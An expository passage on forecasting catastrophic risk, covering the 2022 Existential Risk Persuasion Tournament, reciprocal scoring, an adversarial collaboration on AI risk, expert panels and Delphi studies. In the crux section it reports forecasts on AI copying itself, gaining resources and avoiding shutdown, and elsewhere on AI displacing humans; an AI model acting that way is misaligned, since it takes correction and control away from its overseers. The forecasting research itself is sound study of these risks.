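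Part of the overestimate comes from how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. The models saw only a summary of each game, while the true probabilities depended on its full state. Suppose two cities look the same in the summary, but a fire has a 1% chance in one and a 9% chance in the other. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would say 5% for both. Only the 1% city counts as a rare event in the test, so the forecaster appears to have overestimated fivefold. Some of the overestimate was therefore unavoidable. Lee and colleagues also found that the size of the bias depended on how they asked, and they ran the models at low reasoning settings.

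When the models gave ranges for quantities that grow, such as a civilization's size, they set the upper end too low. The actual value should exceed a calibrated 75th percentile about 25% of the time, but it did so 56% of the time in the strategy game's longest forecasts and 82% of the time in forecasts of historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead. A forecaster can therefore overestimate the chance of a named disaster and still underestimate how large an outbreak will become.

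Nobody has yet put human experts through the same test, so its results don't show whether people's estimates of rare events are too high, but testing experts could. Researchers could also use the test to compare pooling formulas on events with true probabilities of 1% or 0.1%, where the choice of formula matters most.

### How far the record reaches

Most questions in the tournaments and on the websites are about events that will be settled within about a year and have a substantial chance of happening. If all of the Good Judgment Project's 500 or so questions had been about events with a 1% chance, about five would have happened, barely enough to tell a good forecaster from one who always said 3%. If the chance had been one in 10,000, probably none would have happened. The 2026 reanalysis of the tournament replaced every forecast of 0 with 0.1% before pooling. This is sensible for ordinary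 questions, but it means the reanalysis can't be used to learn about risks below one in a thousand.

The Classical Model has a similar limit. With ten calibration questions, analysts can check whether the truth falls outside an expert's 90% range too often, but not whether the expert's one-in-a-thousand value is even roughly right.

There is one partial exception for long horizons. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts about changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons over periods ending as late as 2022. *Long range subjective probability* reports that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Both risks change slowly, so these forecasts are the closest in this record to long-range catastrophe forecasts. But states had acquired nuclear weapons and redrawn borders many times before 1988, so the specialists had precedents to reason from.

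## Tournaments and structured debates on catastrophic risk

Neither a good record on one-year questions nor specialist knowledge shows that someone can judge the chance of human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included both superforecasters, who have such records, and domain experts. It rewarded participants for persuading each other as well as for forecasting accurately.

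### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general. Participants answered 59 questions, many of which had several parts. Some questions, such as how well AI systems would do on a mathematics test, would resolve within two or three years. Others asked for the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, or of extinction, meaning a fall in the population below 5,000.

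*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to estimate the dangers of biological research, describes the debate's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued again and submitted new individual forecasts. In the fourth stage, they could read another merged team's explanations and revise their forecasts one last time. The organisers could see how much the discussion changed people's minds by comparing later forecasts with the independent ones made at the start.

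Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve soon and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for distant questions the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a method in which organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Suppose team A predicts that team B's median probability of a man-made pandemic by 2100 will be 3%, and B's median is 2%. The organisers can score A's prediction as soon as B has answered.

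In this method, if the members of team B study the evidence and report their best estimates, the members of team A can best predict those estimates by studying the same evidence just as carefully. Honest effort is then an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense, meaning that nobody can get a better score by changing only their own behaviour. But copying a well-known figure such as 5% can also be an equilibrium, because it is the best strategy if everyone expects everyone else to do it. Keeping the teams apart makes collusion harder, and choosing forecasters with strong records makes lazy copying less likely. On questions that resolve soon, people who predict other forecasters well also tend to predict events well.

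Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call reciprocal scoring a silver standard and advise caution. It can't reveal a mistake that both teams share, and it gives people a reason to leave out information that only they have. Suppose a virologist's unpublished results point to 20%, but she expects the other team, which hasn't seen them, to say 2%. She would expect to score best by predicting 2%. Tournament participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's, so she could still record her 20%, but reciprocal scoring wouldn't reward her for it.

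### What the two groups forecast

These are the median forecasts for 2100 from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the institute's later reports. In the AI rows, the experts are the AI specialists only.

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
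| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters in every row, and the gap was widest for AI. Dividing the last row by the one above it gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, about 25% for the AI experts and about 18% for the superforecasters. These figures are rough because the median person for one question may not be the median person for the other. They suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction.

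The relative gap also shrank for later dates. The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a 37-fold difference, and for 2100 the difference was eightfold.

Forecasts within each group differed far more than the groups' medians did. Superforecasters' nonzero estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 spanned about 11 orders of magnitude, and some superforecasters gave exactly zero. Most of the AI experts' forecasts for 2100 lay between one in a thousand and near certainty, but their forecasts for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

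Part of this spread may not reflect real differences in belief. Two forecasters who both think extinction by 2030 is absurdly unlikely may write one in a million and one in a trillion because neither has a feel for the difference. The public's answers fell by a factor of 750,000 in the institute's experiment with question formats, which is a reason to suspect this. Even so, the spread makes the choice of pooling formula important. One superforecaster moving from 0.38% to one in a trillion would lower a logarithmic pool of 80 people by about a quarter. The median would barely change, but a median of 0.38% doesn't show that some people in the group thought the risk was thousands of times smaller and others many times larger.

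The superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave even lower estimates. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so in a group where low estimates are common, those who give low estimates will find the group easier to predict, whether or not the estimates are right. Their skill at predicting others' forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

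### Why the two sides did not converge

The tournament's full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), found that participants' estimates converged very little, even though they had months to compare them and prizes for being persuasive. This needs explaining because the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates cannot keep disagreeing.

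Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the participants were "boundedly rational", meaning they reasoned with limited time and attention and looked for evidence that fitted what they already thought. The prospect of an embarrassing result usually restrains this habit, but nobody forecasting for 2100 expects to face one. Consistent with this, people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

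Both findings also fit sincere belief. Someone who thinks that AI is harmless today and will be deadly by 2060 should make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. And a person who finds an argument convincing has some reason to expect that others will too. The bias explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show which side was biased. A superforecaster who doubts the danger can look for confirmation as easily as an expert who fears it, and feedback is just as unlikely to correct either of them.

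Selection could explain why the groups started so far apart. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A survey taken at one time can't show whether studying AI safety makes people worried or worried people are more likely to study it. Selection alone also doesn't explain why the groups stayed apart after they had talked. For that to happen, their members would also have to trust the circles they came from more than their new teammates.

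Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number people have just seen, is another possible explanation. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, close to the AI experts' median of 3%. But the superforecasters could see the same list and ended up more than ten times lower. Anchoring would have brought the two groups closer together if they had been equally susceptible to it, so it works as an explanation only if the experts were much more susceptible. The institute could test this by showing the list to some participants and withholding it from others.

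Lack of effort may also have played a part. One participant, Damien Laird, wrote afterwards that his team's engagement seemed to decline during the tournament. Some participants recalled careless answers, including forecasts that gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, thought that most of the useful persuasion happened in the first couple of weeks, and that the organisers spread the remaining discussion too thinly over the 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might overtake humans.

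### A longer debate between fewer people

The institute tested the effort explanation in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for eight weeks of discussion about AI alone. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

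An existential catastrophe here meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, and most attended sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk.

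| Chance of existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The two medians moved slightly closer, but only partly because of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts because of what they had learned or thought, and four lowered theirs.

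Unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't seem to explain the sceptics' position, since 80 hours and a reading list should then have changed their views more. In a survey at the end, each side also summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Both knew, for instance, that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and that the concerned group thought nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people want.

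The concerned group's list included the argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics left this out of their summary of the concerned position, although their own case rested on the reverse argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die. The two descriptions can give very different probabilities. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 3%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the probability of extinction is 67%. Debating each step more carefully won't settle which list of steps to use.

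Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to starting assumptions of this kind. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often gone extinct after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did when humans reached new continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. This last difference may not carry over to other subjects, because anyone who predicts a break with history has no past example to cite and must rely on theory.

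The study was small, and the organisers chose people partly for being collaborative, so it can't show how most experts would respond. Summarising an argument is also a weak test of understanding it. Still, participants in this kind of exercise often fail to change their opponents' minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, which asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often test their theories in a joint experiment, which the participants in the AI project could not do.

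### The search for cruxes

The collaboration's main task was to find cruxes, which were questions whose answers would change a person's view of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nearly all the candidate cruxes would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on a few dozen of them.

To measure how much a crux matters, write U for the catastrophe and C for the candidate event. Each participant estimated P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), the chance of catastrophe if C happens. The analysts then worked out the chance of catastrophe if C does not happen from the identity

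P(U) = P(C) · P(U | C) + P(not C) · P(U | not C).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28%, so she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic score, her expected penalty is 0.500 before she learns the answer and 0.490 on average afterwards. The answer would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty about the catastrophe, where 100% would mean knowing for certain whether it will happen. Even so, this was a good question by the project's standards. Even the best question on the list removed no more than about 5% of the uncertainty for half of the concerned participants, and no more than about 10% for half of the sceptics.

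The table shows median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't fit the identity exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
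| Leading alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The crux in the first row was the best for bringing the two sides together. It concerned what METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but she thought there was only a 1% chance of one.

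Some of this is unavoidable. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising her estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. People who are nearly certain must expect future evidence to confirm what they think. This makes it hard to find questions on which both sides expect to change their estimates when one side is so confident, but it isn't evidence that the confident side is closed-minded. The period up to 2030 is also less than a tenth of the time to 2100.

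Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. Neither faster economic growth by 2030 nor a government requirement to test AI models before release would change the median estimate in either group. The two groups also mostly cared about different questions. If alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, changed their minds, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6% but the sceptics' would stay the same.

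Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for each group was about its own peers. For the concerned group it was about alignment researchers, and for the sceptics it was about superforecasters. This may be sensible, because if people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than conformity. But it could also produce something like an information cascade, if every superforecaster waits for the others to revise their estimates first.

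The institute continued its search for better questions with *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The paper asked experts to arrange informative questions about AI risk in a simplified probability network, where the answer to one question affects which questions matter next. This could help show how far people would change their estimates if several surprising things happened together, a question the collaboration left open.

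### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The two sides' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. These included extinction, misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI causing average human well-being to fall below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median estimate of the chance that at least one would happen was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

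The outcomes and the horizon had both changed, and answers to a separate question show how much the outcomes mattered. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%. That gap is 32-fold, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe in the forecasts at the end of the project. So some of the sceptics' doubt was about whether AI would kill the last survivors, but most of the remaining gap closed only with the longer horizon.

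Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed sharply about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics therefore expected several centuries in which AI could do almost any intellectual job while people remained in charge.

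The sceptics also did not spread the risk evenly over time. If a 30% risk were constant over a thousand years, about 2.7 percentage points of it would fall before 2100. Their median forecast for the death of most of humanity by then was lower, at 1%, although it covers a narrower set of outcomes. That fits the view that the dangerous period lies far ahead. It is less clear how much anyone should rely on a forecast for the year 3000. Many participants warned that even their forecasts for this century were very uncertain, and if people can believe what they like about 2100 because feedback is so distant, they have even more freedom about a date nine centuries later.

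### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting the parts of each question separately) had resolved. These short-range questions covered AI progress, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

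| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal in 2035, and the experts in 2030. Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the four results together were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That figure treats the results as independent, but faster general progress in AI would make all four more likely. Each result alone is only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts, and the true weight of the evidence is somewhere between these figures.

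This doesn't carry over directly to the risk of extinction. In another part of the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and raised it to 1% if AI matched general human abilities by 2070. So even those who had been wrong about the pace of AI would, by their own reasoning, reach 1%, a third of the AI experts' 3%. The remaining difference is about what powerful AI would do, and test scores are little evidence of that.

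The experts also expected rapid change in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants outperformed the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

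Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

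That is good evidence for pooling short-range forecasts. It doesn't show that the medians for 2100 are accurate, because everyone in the tournament could share a mistaken assumption about how AI will develop, just as both groups underestimated its progress.

The results also don't show whose long-range views deserve more trust. The institute divided participants into quarters by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, so an official can't settle the argument by following the people who have been most accurate so far. Forecasting skill may still matter for long-range risk, since 38 questions, many of them easy to answer with a simple rule, may measure skill poorly. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that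 artificial general intelligence, AI with the general abilities of a human, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What a merged forecast would hide

A government that wanted one number from the 2023 collaboration could pool the two groups' final medians, 20% for the concerned participants and 0.12% for the sceptics. A linear pool gives 10%, and a logarithmic pool gives 1.7%. Neither is near either group's median. By the end of the project, every sceptic's estimate was 2% or below and every concerned participant's was 2.4% or above, so a reader who saw only "10%" would wrongly picture a panel of moderately worried people.

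The single figure would also hide where the groups agree. Several sceptics said that their own estimates were worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should produce the same policy response as a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks to humanity, although their median estimates of the chance of extinction caused by AI differed eightfold. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI in their final answers.

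Pooling forecasts for 2100 also hides disagreement about timing. Suppose a government is considering a slow programme, such as building international institutions to oversee AI, that would do nothing before 2100 but would halve the risk for centuries after that. The sceptics have a reason to fund it, because they expect most of the danger to come later. The concerned group expects the crisis by about 2045, so it would prefer emergency measures and might think the slow programme came too late to matter. Averaging the two groups' forecasts for 2100 doesn't help the government choose between the programmes or divide money between them.

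Keeping the forecasts separate also lets a government learn from events. Suppose it treats the forecasts of the tournament's experts and superforecasters as rival models of the world and starts by giving them equal weight. Their median estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI, 3% and 0.38%, then average 1.7%. If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, which the experts thought nine times as likely as the superforecasters did, Bayes's rule raises the experts' weight from 50% to 90%, and the average rises to 2.7%. If he doesn't, their weight falls only to 48%, and the average barely changes.

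## Expert surveys of catastrophic risk

The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration spent 80 hours on one question about AI, and few specialists could spare that much time. A survey takes much less time per person, so researchers can question hundreds of people and follow up months later. But respondents usually work alone and don't have to answer objections, and they have little to gain from thinking carefully about an event in 2100.

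### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey about AI in June 2025 and plans to continue it through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of more than 300 experts, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The median respondent took 44 minutes to complete a survey. Respondents explain their forecasts in writing but don't debate them.

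These professions made similar forecasts, with only 32 of 408 comparisons showing a statistically significant difference, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Individual experts differed much more. The most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the most cautious quarter expected 10% or less.

Across all the questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Variances add, so a typical expert's distribution is about 70% as wide as the panel's combined one (the square root of one half is 0.71). An official who consults a single expert will therefore get too narrow a range, even if that expert reports her own uncertainty honestly.

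### The 2026 wave on major risks

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt safeguards first.

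The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, slightly below the median superforecaster's 70%, and the public gave it 35%. The experts' median for a global catastrophe by the same date was 2%, about a thirtieth of their figure for the smaller event, so an estimate of the chance of "an AI disaster by 2050" depends heavily on which event is meant.

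Respondents also differed over what counts as AI-related. Some thought AI would soon play a part in every route to catastrophe, while others thought the dangers without AI were substantial. If terrorists used a chatbot to help design a virus, one expert might blame AI for the pandemic and another the terrorists. Their forecasts would then differ even if they agreed about what was going to happen.

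### How panellists changed their minds

In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

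Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Individual changes were often much larger than the average shift, and many were in the opposite direction. An analyst who had surveyed different people each time could easily have missed the average shift, or mistaken a difference between the two groups for a change in opinion.

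These answers show that superforecasters no longer expect much slower progress than experts, but not that they became more worried about catastrophe, because the answers concern AI's impact, which could be good or bad. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, so they had good reason to raise their forecasts.

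### Whether the gap of 2022 has narrowed

A fair comparison with the 2022 tournament requires forecasts that use the same definition of catastrophe and are not conditional on a scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's figures in that form. The table lists them with the tournament's medians and the two scenario forecasts.

| Global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
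|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters has probably narrowed since 2022, although the institute's summary of the 2026 wave gives catastrophe medians only for the experts. If the superforecasters' median had stayed at 2.13%, the gap for 2100 would have shrunk from 5.6-fold to 2.3-fold. For the gap to stay at 5.6-fold, their median would have had to fall to about 0.9% while they were raising their expectations of AI.

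But it may have narrowed because the institute asked different experts. Those in the 2022 row were AI specialists in a tournament that attracted many people from the effective altruism movement, while the newer panel includes economists and prominent academics from several fields. Even assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave a lower figure for 2100 than the 2022 specialists gave without that assumption. The same people would be unlikely to become less worried while AI was advancing faster than they had expected, so the change of experts is the simpler explanation, although better safety measures could also have reassured some of them.

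The institute also collects forecasts from four leading language models. In September 2026, their median forecast for an AI catastrophe was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the experts' figures. Language models overestimated rare events in the simulated cities and strategy games, so their forecasts here may also be too high.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Combining the scenario forecasts into one overall risk requires the probability of each scenario. With only the slow and rapid scenarios, a 23% chance of rapid progress would make the risk by 2100 about 3.8%, and a 10% chance would make it 2.8%. The probability of rapid progress seemed to be available in the panel's first report, which reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that rapid progress would best describe the world in 2030.

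*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) pointed out that the survey asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows how far the two answers can differ. For example, an expert might think rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, more than twice her probability. An expert who trusted the panel completely would give the same answer only if she thought rapid progress had a 22.5% chance.

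The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Under squared error, the first expert should report the average, 22.5%. Under absolute error, she should report 15%, the share she thinks most likely. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread the question.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended the question by arguing that researchers can count votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but not to leave out the direct question, and titotal recommends asking both. Even with the correction, readers can't tell which question each respondent had in mind. For catastrophes, the 2026 wave avoided the problem by also collecting forecasts that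 weren't tied to any scenario.

### What counts as a disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed specialists and superforecasters about nuclear war. The median expert gave a 5% chance that a nuclear event would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. This fivefold gap is close to the one for AI in 2022, although nuclear weapons are eight decades old and their dangers are familiar. Unfamiliarity with a new technology therefore can't be the whole reason that superforecasters give lower estimates than specialists.

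The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, where the superforecasters' median was 1.83% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 with a threshold of about 800 million deaths. One person could not consistently think the larger disaster was more likely than the smaller one, and the extra five years explain only a little of the difference. The surveys had different panels and dates, so this isn't a proven contradiction, but it suggests that people don't adjust their estimates enough for the size of the disaster.

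Adding a condition to a risk estimate can matter as much as changing the threshold. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the risk would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. An official who uses the lower figure has to keep checking whether language models have gained those abilities.

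Small changes in definition also shift forecasts of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

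### What a Delphi process does to dissent

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. The study had three rounds in late 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 AI risks they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an equally grave intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

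If governments and companies took no extra precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% with practical precautions. These figures can't simply be added up, because the overall chance of a catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they could only happen together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the joint probability.

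Most of the difference between 21.5% and the other panel's 0.3% by 2030 comes from the harm threshold. The other panel's smaller harm event, which used the same $100 billion figure, is a closer match. Experts gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. That is still below 21.5%, even though 50 deaths alone would have met the threshold and any kind of AI risk counted.

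The Delphi's answer format may explain part of what remains. An expert who had no idea how severe a risk was and divided 100 points evenly among the five boxes would give 20 to "catastrophic". The experts didn't all do this, since their average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49 out of 5 and an even split gives 3. But a form with five boxes still encourages people to put something in the last one. The financial thresholds also left a gap between "severe", which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which began at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion had no box. The researchers had raised the threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already cause more than that much damage a year.

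The repeated rounds are supposed to remove disagreements caused by misread definitions, and anonymity keeps junior experts from deferring to famous ones. But seeing the group's answers can also make people's estimates converge when nobody has learned anything, as it did with the Zurich students. If eight of ten experts say 5% and two say 50%, the mean is 14%. If the two dissenters then move halfway to 5%, the mean falls to 9.5%. If they get tired and leave instead, it falls to 5%. The median is 5% throughout, so it doesn't reflect either change.

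In this study, 58 of the 272 experts did not finish all three rounds. The researchers pre-filled later rounds with each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to keep a dissenting view. A careful Delphi team would compare the first-round answers of experts who left and experts who stayed, and publish the results of every round.

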